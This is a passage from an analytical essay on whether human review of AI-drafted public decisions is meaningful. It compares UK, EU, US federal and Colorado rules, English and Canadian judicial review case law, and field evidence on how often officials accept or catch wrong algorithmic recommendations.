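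Data protection law would therefore probably allow a British council to refuse the café's licence without an officer's involvement, although the council would still need statutory power to decide that way. Decisions on asylum and disability benefits are harder to automate, because the files contain a lot of special category data.

These safeguards no longer apply once a person is meaningfully involved. Huq (2026) points out in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that this is true even if the AI materially influences the outcome, and argues that a separate common-law duty to inquire should then apply. Oddly, an applicant refused by a computer can demand human intervention under data protection law, while one refused by a hurried officer may receive nothing comparable. The hurried refusal may also count legally as solely automated, but the council classifies it first and has little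 reason to classify it that way. An applicant who disagrees then faces the problem Sinclair describes of disproving a review that only the council could see.

The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, which is about recruitment, says employers can either involve people meaningfully or automate the decision and apply the safeguards. A public authority could make the same choice for many decisions. An openly automated refusal with a quick way to reach a human might well serve the café owner better than a nominal review, since the owner could send the certificate again.

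The ICO's most detailed test for meaningful human review is in draft guidance published for consultation on 31 March 2026. According to *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the reviewer should have the discretion and authority to alter the decision, understand the system's logic and limits, and consider the data behind the decision. The review must happen before the decision takes effect. Spot checks are not enough, because nobody reviews the other cases. Designing the system or entering the data does not count either. The organisation should also keep a record of what the human did.

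The café officer would fail this test too. In the ICO's own, easier example, a clocking-in system reports that an employee is often late, and a manager issues a warning "following a review of that data". Here the ICO assumes that the manager reviewed the data properly, which is the point people are likely to dispute.

The draft may also give the council a defence. The ICO suggests that software makes no decision when it only applies a simple rule set by a human, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. The council could say that it had decided in advance to refuse anyone whose insurance ends too early. But before applying that rule, the software had to work out which date on the certificate was the expiry date, and it got this wrong. It would be strange if the owner lost protection from that error because the insurance rule was simple.

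The ICO will also use its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), as material for a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. The code is clearly needed, as the accompanying *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

### The "principal basis" test in Washington

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22. Federal agencies instead follow memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025 by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office. It requires extra safeguards for "high-impact" AI, including impact assessments, adequate training for staff and a chance for people to appeal. AI is high-impact if its output "serves as a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect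 on rights or safety. An agency's chief AI officer can waive the safeguards.

The Department of Homeland Security has used human review to keep several tools out of this category. The memorandum presumed that these tools were high-impact, but the department said that staff did not fully rely on their outputs. In *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, Froude (2026) calls this a loophole. She is an analyst at Democracy Forward, a legal organisation that regularly challenges the Trump administration in court.

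One of Froude's examples is a network of surveillance towers at the border, whose software picks out people, vehicles and animals in camera images and alerts border agents. The department says the software "merely alerts to the presence of an item it was trained to detect". Froude replies that officers cannot watch the entire border themselves, so the alerts determine where armed agents go. How much the alert matters depends on the decision. It may well be the main reason for sending a patrol, while an arrest may rest mostly on what the agents find when they arrive.

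Froude also argues more broadly that people cannot unsee an AI output, so whatever they do next rests partly on it. This argument goes too far, because if any influence were enough, nearly every tool whose output somebody reads would be high-impact, and the word "principal" would have no purpose. The department's position has a similar flaw. The memorandum refers to "a" principal basis, so there can be more than one, and an output can be a principal basis for a decision even if staff do not rely on it fully.

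If a federal officer refuses a benefit for the reason in the draft and looks at nothing else, it is hard to identify any other principal basis for the decision. An officer who examines the evidence independently has a better case that the draft was not the principal basis. However, agencies classify their own tools, and they classify each tool as a whole. A department can therefore base its classification on the careful review described in its procedures, even if many officers spend 31 seconds on a file.

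### Colorado's presumption

Colorado assumes that a recommendation mattered if the decision-maker saw it. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to important decisions from 1 January 2027 if software "materially influences" them. This means that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. The law doesn't cover a tool that only summarises information for a human, provided the tool produces no recommendation or other inference that materially influences the decision. "Suggest Reject" would normally count as an influence, while a summary like the Home Office's might not.

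The state's attorney general adopted detailed rules on 19 November 2026, according to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters. Under Rule 6.2, an output such as a score or recommendation is "presumed to Materially Influence" a decision if the organisation reviews it before or during the decision-making process. To rebut the presumption, the organisation needs evidence that the person deciding independently analysed substantial information other than the output. That person must also have had enough time, the necessary expertise and the authority to do their own review.

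In the rules' hiring example, a manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees each candidate's AI score. The law still presumes that the score influenced the decision, but the manager can probably rebut this presumption with evidence of the review. A manager who hires the highest-scoring candidate without looking at anything else has no such evidence and cannot rebut it. The law firm Fisher Phillips, which Staney quotes, concludes that "a human made the final call" is not a rebuttal by itself.

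Under the rules, a decision by an employer that is inconsistent with the software's output also counts as evidence of meaningful human review. This makes some sense, because an employer that never disagrees with the software may not be reviewing anything. But an override can be a mistake, and an employer could encourage unnecessary overrides to improve its records.

If the presumption stands, a person who receives an adverse decision is entitled to a notice within 30 days explaining the software's role. They can ask for a human review, which the organisation must finish within 45 days. AI "may not assist" in this second review, and the reviewer must consider the available primary evidence and must not "default to the system output". An officer reconsidering the café's application would therefore have to open the certificate. But the statute requires the review only "to the extent commercially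 reasonable", which gives organisations some room to refuse.

Business groups opposed the presumption. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that an October draft went beyond the statute. The attorney general had already considered two standards in the August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026). According to the law blog Byte Back (2026), existing workflows would satisfy one of them more easily than the other.

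It is unclear whether these duties bind a state agency. The statute covers "essential government services and public benefits", including decisions about eligibility, which suggests lawmakers had public decisions in mind. But the duties fall on a deployer, defined as "a person doing business in Colorado", and the statute neither names state agencies nor exempts them. It is also part of a consumer protection code aimed at conduct in the course of a business or occupation. The duties apply much more clearly to a private contractor that assesses benefit claims for the state than to the agency itself. The café would face another obstacle, because permission for pavement tables is probably not an essential government service.

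Enforcement may also be slow. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and the legislature funded less than half of one full-time job to do it. Staney reports that the rules were not yet final in early December, and that a court order has suspended enforcement until two weeks after a judge rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI.

California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day as Colorado's, but *Navigating the California and Colorado ADMT rules* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes their threshold as "vastly different". They apply to certain businesses, and only when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They therefore don't cover a decision by a recruiter who reads a score, analyses it with other information and has the power to disagree. In Colorado, the employer would have to prove that the recruiter did so.

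Colorado's rules are also the only ones here that directly address whether the reviewer had enough time. Under the other rules, a supervisor's one-minute limit would matter mainly as evidence that the officer could not have considered the data. The table compares each regime's criteria.

| Regime | Time | Information | Competence | Authority | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR Article 22 and regulators' guidelines | No set minimum | All the relevant data | Able to judge whether to change the decision | Power to change it | The organisation must be able to show that it complies |
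| EU: AI Act Articles 14 and 26, for high-risk systems | No set minimum, but overseers need adequate support | The system's limits, how to interpret its output, and the risk of automation bias | Necessary competence and training | Power to disregard, override or stop the system | Logs for at least six months |
| UK: Article 22A and the ICO's draft guidance | Review before the decision takes effect, with no set minimum | The data and factors behind the decision | Training in the system's logic, limits and risks | Discretion to alter the decision | A record of how the human took part |
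| US federal agencies: M-25-21 | Not part of the "principal basis" test | Not part of the test | Adequate training if the AI is high-impact | Not part of the test | The agency classifies its own tools |
| Colorado: rebutting the presumption | The time "reasonably necessary" for the review | Substantial information other than the output | Expertise in the subject | Power to conduct an independent review | The organisation must produce evidence, and keep compliance records for three years |

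## What courts ask about a decision that followed an AI recommendation

Courts have no special ground of review for decisions made with AI. A café owner asking a court to set aside a refusal must rely on grounds that judges developed for human officials, and some fit the case much better than others. The grounds discussed here come mainly from English law, though Canadian, Australian and American courts apply broadly similar ideas.

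### Surrendering or narrowing discretion

An official who has the power to make a decision must not let someone else make it. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970), the housing minister refused permission to dig gravel on farmland because his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. He had the power to refuse and did so in his own name, but the court quashed the refusal because the agriculture minister had effectively made it. An official who confirms whatever the software recommends is in a similar position.

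An authority also must not apply a policy so rigidly that nobody can argue for an exception. Lawyers call this fettering a discretion. In *British Oxygen v Board of Trade* (1970), the House of Lords allowed the board to refuse grants for all items costing under £25, even to a company that had spent over £4 million on cylinders costing about £20 each. But the board had to remain willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. The council's insurance rule would probably pass this test, but it is harder to show that anyone was listening when the form has no comments box and the officer checking it has a minute per file. Sales (2025) lists "loss of responsiveness to individual circumstances" among the risks of automating administrative decisions.

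The council would answer that its officer could have chosen "Override" but agreed with the draft. One unopened certificate suggests carelessness on one file, so the owner would need more evidence, such as logs showing several hundred refusals confirmed at the same speed. A more basic difficulty is that, if the law makes insurance compulsory, the officer had no discretion to surrender on that point. The officer only had to establish whether insurance was in place, and got it wrong.

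### Ignored facts, irrelevant facts and plain mistakes

That mistake is the owner's best argument. Since *E v Home Secretary* (2004), English courts can set aside a decision for a factual error if the true fact is uncontentious and verifiable, the applicant was not responsible for the error, and the error played a material part in the reasoning. The certificate shows that cover runs until 28 February 2027, the owner uploaded a legible copy, and the supposed expiry was the only reason for refusing, so a sensible council would concede before the hearing. The owner doesn't have to prove anything about the software, or even know that it exists.

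The owner could also argue that the officer ignored relevant evidence by not opening the certificate. This is much the same as arguing factual error, but it depends on the log, while the certificate and the letter are enough to show the error.

Irrelevant facts are a bigger problem when a model produces a score. Suppose the café's score fell because a previous tenant at the same address had attracted noise complaints. If the council refused the licence for that reason, it would have relied on something irrelevant to the new owner. But an officer who sees only "Suggest Reject" can't know this, and the developers of some models may be unable to say which facts lowered the score.

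In 2019 Deanna Amato challenged a debt that Australia's Robodebt scheme had calculated from her averaged income. The Federal Court declared the demand invalid because the information available could not have satisfied a decision-maker that she owed the money. The government had agreed to the order, so it carries less weight as a precedent than a contested judgment. But the same reasoning would apply if an officer had confirmed the debt.

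### The duty to inquire

Sometimes an official reads the whole file, but it doesn't contain enough information for the decision. The leading English case on this is *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside* (1977). A newly elected council had dropped its predecessor's plan to replace its grammar schools with comprehensives. It had to select pupils before the school year began, and teachers were threatening not to cooperate. Huq recounts that the education secretary doubted the council could do this in time, considered its decision unreasonable and ordered it to carry out the old plan.

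The House of Lords held that the order was unlawful. Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The right question was whether the difficulties made it unreasonable for the council to proceed, not whether the selection procedure was satisfactory. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not established whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without the teachers.

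In the café's case, the right question for the officer is whether the insurance lasts until 30 September, not just whether the draft sounds plausible. The reasonable step was to open a link, which takes much less work than investigating a council's school admissions.

Later courts have limited the duty. In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), a group that included distant relatives of Richard III argued unsuccessfully that the justice secretary should have consulted more widely before licensing the removal and reburial of the king's skeleton. Huq explains that the authority has the main say over what to investigate and how far to go, and that a court will not intervene just because further inquiries would have been sensible. It intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had the information it needed. The missing information must be so central that deciding without it was irrational.

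This is a form of *Wednesbury* review, named after a 1947 case. Under it, a court sets aside only a decision that no reasonable authority could have made. The café owner could probably meet even this standard, because the certificate was the only evidence on the only reason for refusal. It would be much harder to challenge a decision because the officer failed to measure the pavement again.

*Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* reports that claimants routinely use the *Tameside* duty and have won cases on planning, homelessness, asylum housing and tax, although the standard sounds almost impossible to meet. Courts scrutinise decisions more closely in some contexts than in others. Kumar-Banerjee (2026), in *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy*, describes a recent case suggesting that the home secretary sometimes has a more onerous duty when detaining migrants. The Court of Appeal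 said in *Balajigari* (2019) that the wider an authority's discretion, the more important it is to have the relevant information.

### Must the authority investigate the software too?

Huq argues that an authority must find out about software that materially influences its decisions. On this view, the authority needs reasonable grounds to think that the tool is suitable for the decision and reliable enough for the way staff use it. The more heavily staff rely on the tool, the more the authority should find out about it.

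A tool can be unsuitable even when it works as designed. Huq's example is a homelessness tool that predicts how past applications were decided instead of applying the statutory test. In England, that test can include whether the applicant is "vulnerable", which councils judged until 2015 by comparing the applicant with an ordinary homeless person. The Supreme Court then held in *Hotak v Southwark* that the comparison should be with an ordinary person who becomes homeless, who may well be healthier and better able to cope. A model trained on the older decisions could predict them perfectly and still reproduce the wrong test. An officer who relied on it would fail Lord Diplock's first question.

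Reliability is hard to judge from a supplier's brochure. Williams, in *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making*, points out that overall accuracy may be the wrong measure if some errors are more serious than others. Suppose a licensing tool checks 1,000 applications, gets 970 right and suggests rejecting 60. If 25 of those 60 are wrong, the supplier can truthfully advertise 97 per cent accuracy although more than four in ten proposed refusals are mistakes. A council that asks only about overall accuracy will not learn how often the proposed refusals are wrong, which its officers need to know.

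*R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), a case about live facial recognition, gives Huq some support. The Court of Appeal found that the force had broken its statutory equality duty because it had not taken reasonable steps to check whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer wanted to keep its training data secret, but the court said this did not relieve the force of its own duty. *Bridges* applied an equality statute rather than the *Tameside* duty, so it doesn't settle the wider question, but it does show that a court can require a public authority to investigate a product it bought.

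Paul Craig, a leading scholar of administrative law, would go further than Huq. He argues that the duty to inquire should be more demanding when AI contributes significantly to a decision, and questions whether *Wednesbury* review is strict enough. Alternatively, he suggests a more searching review where AI threatens fundamental rights or other important interests. His concern is understandable, because under the ordinary *Wednesbury* standard a council could defend a mediocre test by saying that another reasonable council might have been satisfied with it.

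Huq replies that the existing standard can already deal with this. What an authority needs to know to decide rationally depends on the circumstances, so when it relies heavily on software, information about the software's reliability may become central. The authority then has to find out more, but the threshold for a court to intervene stays the same.

I think Huq is right about the extreme cases. An authority that bases refusals on an untested tool would probably lose under either approach, and courts already examine asylum decisions very closely. The disagreement matters more for a council that tested the software on 50 certificates, none from the café's insurer. Under Craig's approach, a judge could ask whether that testing was adequate, while under Huq's the judge would ask whether any reasonable council could have thought it was, and the council would probably win.

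Thorough testing does not by itself make an individual refusal lawful. Software that reads 99 certificates in 100 correctly may satisfy Huq's duty and still misread the café's certificate. The owner would then go back to arguing factual error.

### Unfair procedure and a secret score

Whether the council should have contacted the owner before refusing depends partly on the owner's history. Following *McInnes v Onslow-Fane* (1978), English courts generally expect an authority to do less for a first-time licence applicant than for someone renewing a licence. The café had permission for the same tables last year, so the owner has a fair argument that the council should have raised the certificate's apparent expiry and allowed a reply. The argument would be stronger if the software had marked the certificate as a possible forgery. In *Balajigari*, the court held that the Home Office should have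 given migrants a chance to answer its suspicions of dishonesty before refusing their applications.

Knowing the accusation may not help an applicant much if they can't see how the software reached it. *State v. Loomis* (2016), an early American case on this problem, involved a sentencing judge rather than a government office. Prosecutors in Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. His pre-sentence report contained high scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. The judge mentioned the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison.

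Loomis argued that this denied him due process, because the company treated its method as a trade secret and he could not test whether the scores were accurate. He also objected that the scores described groups of offenders and not him personally. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the appeal because Loomis could check the answers and public records that went into the scores, and the sentencing judge had given other reasons for the sentence.

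The court did bar judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and from making a score the determinative factor in a sentence. Reports that contain the scores must also carry written warnings, including that the method is secret and that some studies question its treatment of minority offenders. A judge who reads these warnings is told to be cautious but not how much to discount a particular score. A judge who has been influenced by a score can also usually find other reasons for the same sentence.

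A federal court in Texas was more receptive the following year. Houston's school district used a private company's secret formula to rate teachers, who could lose their jobs over poor scores. The judge allowed the teachers' due process claim to go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check their scores, and the district settled. For the café owner, access to the extracted data would be enough, since anyone who saw "Expiry date: 1 March 2026" beside the certificate could spot the error. Access to the data is much less useful when the dispute is about how a model weighed it.

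### Inadequate reasons and Canada's Chinook cases

Because the reason in the council's letter is clear, though false, a complaint that the reasons are inadequate would be weak in England. It would be a good complaint if the council had written only that the application "did not meet the requirements". Canadian courts ask more broadly whether the reasons justify the result in light of the evidence, and the certificate would be enough to undermine the council's reasons there.

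Canada's Federal Court has heard many challenges to refusals prepared with Chinook, an Excel-based tool the immigration department developed in 2018. It arranges information from applicants' files in columns and offers officers ready-made refusal reasons to adapt. According to Karas and Asadi (2026), in *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*, the department says that Chinook contains no AI and does not recommend decisions. It is therefore simpler than the café's tool, but applicants have made the arguments one would expect against a "Suggest Reject" system.

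Courts have mostly rejected claims that the software, rather than an officer, made the decision. In *Haghshenas* (2023), the applicant argued that AI had produced his work permit refusal. The Federal Court accepted that AI had assembled some of the input, but found that an officer had made the decision. The department describes Chinook differently. The court said it would judge the refusal on its reasonableness, "whether or not artificial intelligence was used". In *Raja*, later that year, the applicant had no evidence that Chinook had made the officer overlook anything important.

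The applicant in *Espinosa Cotacachi* (2024) pointed out that the officer had decided quickly and refused her relatives for similar reasons. The court replied that the family had submitted the same documents, so different reasons would have been more worrying. In *Pjetracaj* (2025), nothing showed that the officer had used Chinook. Mondaq's *How to challenge a legal decision made with AI* suggests these rulings may be creating a requirement of "clear evidence" that the tool made the decision unfair or unreasonable.

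Applicants have done better when they challenged the reasons for a refusal instead of the use of the tool. In *Safarian* (2023), the judge accepted that standard wording is not automatically improper, but set the refusal aside because the reasoning was illogical. In *Khosravi* (2023), the officer seemed to have picked out a few facts and ticked the matching boxes, missing the point of the application. The Federal Court judge did not know whether Chinook had caused this, but did not need to, because using such a tool "does not relieve officers from the duty to fully consider an application".

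*Mehrara* (2024) shows both approaches. Fatemah Mehrara, a chemical engineer from Iran, had run a production business that stopped during the pandemic. She wanted to study management in Canada before starting another. The officer did not see a "logical progression" in this plan. Her lawyers filed a 1,105-page affidavit about Chinook and related technology, and estimated from the processing times that the officer could not have read everything.

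The Federal Court (2024) called the argument about the officer's discretion speculative. It noted that the time estimate rested on untested assumptions, and declined to drop the legal presumption that officers have considered all the evidence. But it set aside the officer's refusal because she had not explained why she doubted a detailed study plan that answered her concerns.

The department deletes Chinook's working material every day, so there was nothing left to disclose. Justice Battista did not think this mattered in Mehrara's case, because he could compare her evidence with the reasons. He added that routine deletion "may not reflect best practice", particularly where the system has flagged an applicant as a risk. *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, from Administrative Law Matters, summarises his decision as entitling people to know "not much at all" about the use of AI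 in decisions on their cases.

A draft recommendation should be harder to keep out of court than Chinook's output. In Battista, the court relied on evidence that Chinook only organised information and did not influence officers by recharacterising it. A draft that says "Suggest Reject. Insurance expired" does influence the officer by recharacterising the information, so it is relevant to how the officer reached the refusal.

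Karas (2026) likewise finds in *AI and accountability* that broad attacks on automation have generally failed, while challenges to specific faults in the reasoning have had more success. Those specific challenges may become less effective as officers use language models to write reasons. Judges noticed a problem in *Khosravi* because the ready-made sentences did not fit the application. A language model can write fluent paragraphs that mention the applicant's degree, business and study plan, even if the officer read about none of them. Comparing the reasons with the evidence would still expose outright errors, but it would reveal little about whether a person had thought about the case.

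### The 2026 opinion on Britain's asylum tools

The Open Rights Group's legal opinion *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (March 2026) applies these grounds to a current British system in more detail than any other work. In it, three barristers, Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson, examined the Home Office's interview summaries and a second tool that searches and summarises information about asylum seekers' home countries.

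The barristers concentrated on the duty to inquire, which they consider heightened because of what is at stake in an asylum claim. They did not rely on the argument that officers had surrendered their discretion, because officers appeared to be using the tools as an aid. They think the Home Office needs to measure how often each tool is inaccurate, check whether it worsens decisions or discriminates, and compare it with other ways of saving time. They say it should keep monitoring all of this after the rollout. For the search tool, the department had reported only that 5 per cent of users were not confident in its accuracy, which measures users' opinions rather than the tool's error rate.

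They also warn that an officer who reads the summary instead of the transcript may miss relevant evidence or adopt a factual error. They argue that it is not enough for the software to have taken a fact into account if the officer has not. This must be right, because otherwise an authority could defend any refusal by showing that a computer had processed the whole file.

The opinion is advice to a campaign group, not a ruling, and parts of it are open to challenge. It says officers have no clear guidance to consider all the original material, yet it quotes a Home Office reply that refers to a requirement to review the full transcript. It also cites the pilot's failure rate as evidence that decisions may contain errors, although officers never saw the summaries that failed. The higher failure rate since the rollout strengthens that argument.

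Its best proposal is to give claimants a right to know about the tools and see their output. A claimant can often tell at once that a summary has confused two arrests, and sending them the summary would cost very little. *Mehrara* supports the opposite view, but Chinook, the tool in that case, mostly rearranged an applicant's own information, whereas a summary can leave out the sentence on which the claim depends.

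### Proving that AI was involved

An applicant who does not know that an AI tool was used cannot complain that nobody tested it. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that people often do not know that AI is being used in ways that affect them. Local Government Lawyer's *How AI could rewrite homelessness law* warns that, without a duty to disclose, applicants and courts may struggle to tell whether a tool influenced a homelessness decision.

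The British government has a public register of algorithmic tools, but neither asylum tool was on it when the barristers signed their opinion in February 2026. The Home Office had also refused to publish its assessments of the tools' effects on privacy and equality. It had withheld the instructions given to the summary tool as well, citing security.

In England, an authority defending a judicial review has a duty of candour to explain fully and truthfully how it made the decision. This should lead it to disclose the draft recommendation and the log. But the duty is of limited use to somebody still deciding whether to sue, who normally has to act promptly and within three months. In Canada, a Federal Court judge told one applicant's lawyer in 2023 that a judicial review hearing "is not an examination for discovery", so the government's lawyer did not have to answer his questions.

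Applicants therefore have to look for clues. Mario Bellissimo, an immigration lawyer, told Daily Hive about a case in which the refusal reasons had exactly the same timestamp as the processing of the application. That is a good reason to ask questions but fairly weak proof, because an officer might read a file for an hour and then save everything at once. A log like the café council's would be much better evidence, but councils have an unfortunate incentive not to keep one, because they are harder to challenge without it.

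### What the owner gets by winning

The café owner would usually get a new decision but no damages. An English court will rarely grant the licence itself, and it must generally refuse any remedy if the result would very probably have been much the same without the error. This rule should not prevent the café owner from getting a remedy, because the insurance was valid. But it would prevent an applicant whose certificate had expired from getting one, even if the officer had confirmed the refusal without reading anything.

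A new decision on a seasonal licence may do the owner little good if the court rules in October, after the summer has ended. In *Mehrara*, the judge ordered a different officer to decide the applications again, but did not say what software that officer could use. If the café's council got a similar order and changed nothing else, the new officer would still see "Suggest Reject" at the top of the screen.

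## How often officers accept recommendations, and whether they catch the wrong ones

If a court orders the council to decide the café's case again, the owner needs the second officer to notice what the first one missed. The catch rate would show how likely that is, but few public authorities can know theirs. Override rates are easier to collect because the software can record each override, whereas a file with a missed mistake looks like any other confirmed file.

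Suppose two licensing offices each receive 200 drafts that say "Suggest Reject". The fractions in the table are averages over many such batches.

| | First office | Second office |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 20 | 10 |
| Wrong drafts that officers catch | 30%, or 6 | 90%, or 9 |
| Correct drafts that officers overturn | 2% of 180, or 3.6 | 0.3% of 190, or about 0.6 |
| Override rate | 4.8% | 4.8% |
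| Wrong refusals that remain | 14 | 1 |

Both offices override about one draft in twenty, but the first issues 14 wrong refusals and the second only one. More than a third of the first office's overrides are themselves mistakes that give licences to people who don't qualify. The override rate depends on how often the software is wrong, how well officers spot its errors and how often they reject good advice, so the rate alone cannot show whether human review is meaningful. Colorado's rules treat decisions that depart from the software's output as evidence of meaningful review, so both offices would get the same credit.

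To calculate a catch rate, somebody has to know which drafts were wrong. Most of the published field records lack that information.

### Job centres in Poland

In 2014 Polish job centres began using software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, based on how close they seemed to finding work. The software used 24 pieces of information about each person, and the profile determined what help they could apply for. A clerk could accept the profile or change it. Early statistics suggested that clerks changed just under 1 in 100 profiles, according to *Poland*, an article by AlgorithmWatch, which investigates automated decisions.

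HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), by the researcher Jędrzej Niklas, reports that many clerks rubber-stamped the profiles, treating the computer as the final decision-maker. Others used the profile as part of a wider assessment, and some adjusted it to suit what the unemployed person wanted. The override figure may miss some of those adjustments. Clerks recorded answers by choosing from fixed lists, including a list of 22 possible obstacles to finding work. A clerk who disagreed with a profile could perhaps have chosen a different answer and accepted the new result, which the system would have counted as agreement.

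Clerks also accepted profiles despite having a low opinion of them. In an official evaluation, 44 per cent of job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80 per cent wanted the system changed. A high acceptance rate is therefore poor evidence that staff trust the software. It is also poor evidence of how many profiles were wrong, because nobody had correct profiles to compare them with.

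Fundacja Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights group, had used interviews and statistics from 100 labour offices to argue that people should be able to appeal against their profile. Poland's Constitutional Court ruled against the scheme in 2018 on the narrower ground that parliament should have specified by statute what data the tool could use. The government then moved to abolish the scheme by December 2019.

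### Spanish police and VioGén

Spanish police have used a program called VioGén since 2007 to estimate the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. An officer goes through a form with the woman, and a formula turns the answers into a risk level that helps determine how she is protected. Women at the highest levels may get police guards, while those at the lowest get occasional discreet checks.

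Spanish police officers accept the VioGén risk score about 95 per cent of the time, according to two New York Times reports published in The Star, *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) and *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) traces the figure to a 2014 study. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, about an outside audit that began in 2021, also gives 95 per cent, and Sanz Gallardo's *AI that suggests solutions* (2026) cites Eticas for it. These could be separate measurements that agree, but it is at least as likely that some of the sources repeat one old number.

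The figure is for the earlier version of VioGén. In January 2025 the government announced VioGén 2, which can no longer label a woman as facing no risk and requires police to enter more information. None of these sources gives an acceptance rate for the new version.

AlgorithmWatch says officers can raise the score by hand but does not mention whether they can lower it. If they could only raise it, then in all of the other 5 per cent of cases the officer thought the woman was in more danger than the score indicated, and the record would contain no information about scores that were too high.

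More is known about scores that were too low. Interior ministry figures in The Star show that about 8 per cent of women scored at negligible risk and 14 per cent of those scored at low risk have reported being harmed again. The New York Times examined a judicial review of 98 killings and found that VioGén had scored 55 of the women at negligible or low risk. The review covered only 98 of the 247 women killed since 2007 after an assessment, so Sanz Gallardo's figure of 55 of 247 uses the wrong total.

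It is alarming that 55 of the 98 women killed had been classified as facing little risk, but officers did not necessarily miss 55 obvious mistakes. In November 2024, about 85 per cent of women with active cases were in that group. If the scores had been worthless, roughly the same share of the women killed should have come from it, but only 56 per cent did. The comparison is rough because the periods differ, but it suggests that the scores had some predictive value. A 2017 study by the official in charge of VioGén and his team also found some predictive value. Given one case with later violence and one without, the tool scored the violent case higher between 66 and 80 per cent of the time.

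A low risk score will sometimes prove wrong even if everyone did their job. A score that contradicts evidence available at the time is a different matter. In February 2018 Itziar P., a psychologist in Castellón, reported her husband to the police. She had recordings of him saying "We will all end up dead and me in jail", and said that he had slapped one of their two small children. The officer entered her answers and reported a low risk. Partly because of that report, a judge refused to bar the husband from seeing the children, and seven months later he killed both children.

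VioGén's form at the time did not properly cover danger to children. An officer could have checked every answer against the woman's statement and found nothing wrong with the score, because the error came from what the form left out. To catch it, the officer had to consider the family's situation independently of the form, and few officers had specialist training. The Guardia Civil, one of Spain's two national police forces, had 654 officers in its women and children teams in 2017, far fewer than one per police station.

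### When the tool stops recommending release

Since 2013, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used a tool that recommends whether to detain or release people the agency arrests. At first, ICE officers overrode recommendations far more often than Polish clerks did. They rejected nearly 22 per cent in the first year, according to a 2015 government review described in Vice's *ICE modified its risk assessment software so it automatically recommends detention*. The rate fell to 7.6 per cent after ICE changed the algorithm in 2014.

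Officers agreed with the algorithm more often because ICE had changed it, not because they had become much more obedient. *Punishing with Impunity*, which uses data released under freedom of information law, finds that the tool recommended release or bond for fewer and fewer categories of people over time, and that officers used detention punitively. If software is changed to recommend something closer to what officers already prefer, they will override it less often, even if they think as hard as before and no more of the recommendations are right.

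A later change to the tool gives better evidence of how much its recommendations affect officers' decisions. In 2017 ICE removed "release" from the recommendations the tool could make, although officers could still release people. Because the change was sudden, *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* could estimate its effect by comparing decisions before and after it. Releases fell from around 10 per cent of all decisions to around 5 per cent.

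At ICE, the recommendation changed abruptly while the people arrested probably did not, so the tool is the likely cause of the change in officers' decisions. Acceptance figures from Poland or Spain cannot show such an effect, because officers there might have reached the same conclusions without the software. The ICE comparison still does not establish which releases were correct. Officers might have been releasing people who later missed their hearings, or detaining people who posed no danger.

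The complaint in *New York Civil Liberties Union v. United States Immigration and Customs Enforcement* quotes a news report that detentions of people with no criminal history tripled to more than 43,000 in 2017. The software can account for only part of that rise, because 2017 was also the first year of an administration that had ordered a broad increase in immigration arrests.

### Allegheny County's accidental experiment

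Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced a risk tool in August 2016 at its child abuse hotline, where staff decide which calls to investigate. The tool uses the county's records about a family to produce a score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted chance that somebody will report the child again or that the county will remove the child from home. If the removal score is 18 or more, the screen labels the investigation "mandatory", and staff need a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

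A software fault made it possible to study wrong recommendations in real cases. Some database queries wrongly returned zero, so the tool calculated scores from incorrect family histories. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores with the correct data and compared them with the scores staff had seen up to December 2017.

Staff investigated 66 per cent of the cases labelled mandatory, and 57 per cent of those labelled mandatory only because of an error. They therefore rejected 43 per cent of the wrong labels. Because they rejected about a third of all the labels, they would have rejected about a third of the wrong ones even if they could not tell them apart from the others. The difference of about nine points is a better measure of how well they recognised mistakes than the 43 per cent.

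Staff did much better when the tool had underestimated the risk. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose score should have been higher and around 30 per cent of the rest. The results of the home visits support these choices. Social workers accepted for services more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others in that range.

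The staff could catch errors without knowing about the fault because they had the phone call and could open the county's records, which still contained the correct history. They had also learned to screen calls before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that these conditions helped, and ask whether people hired after the tool's arrival would do as well. The fault was not a designed experiment, so the study cannot establish how much each condition contributed.

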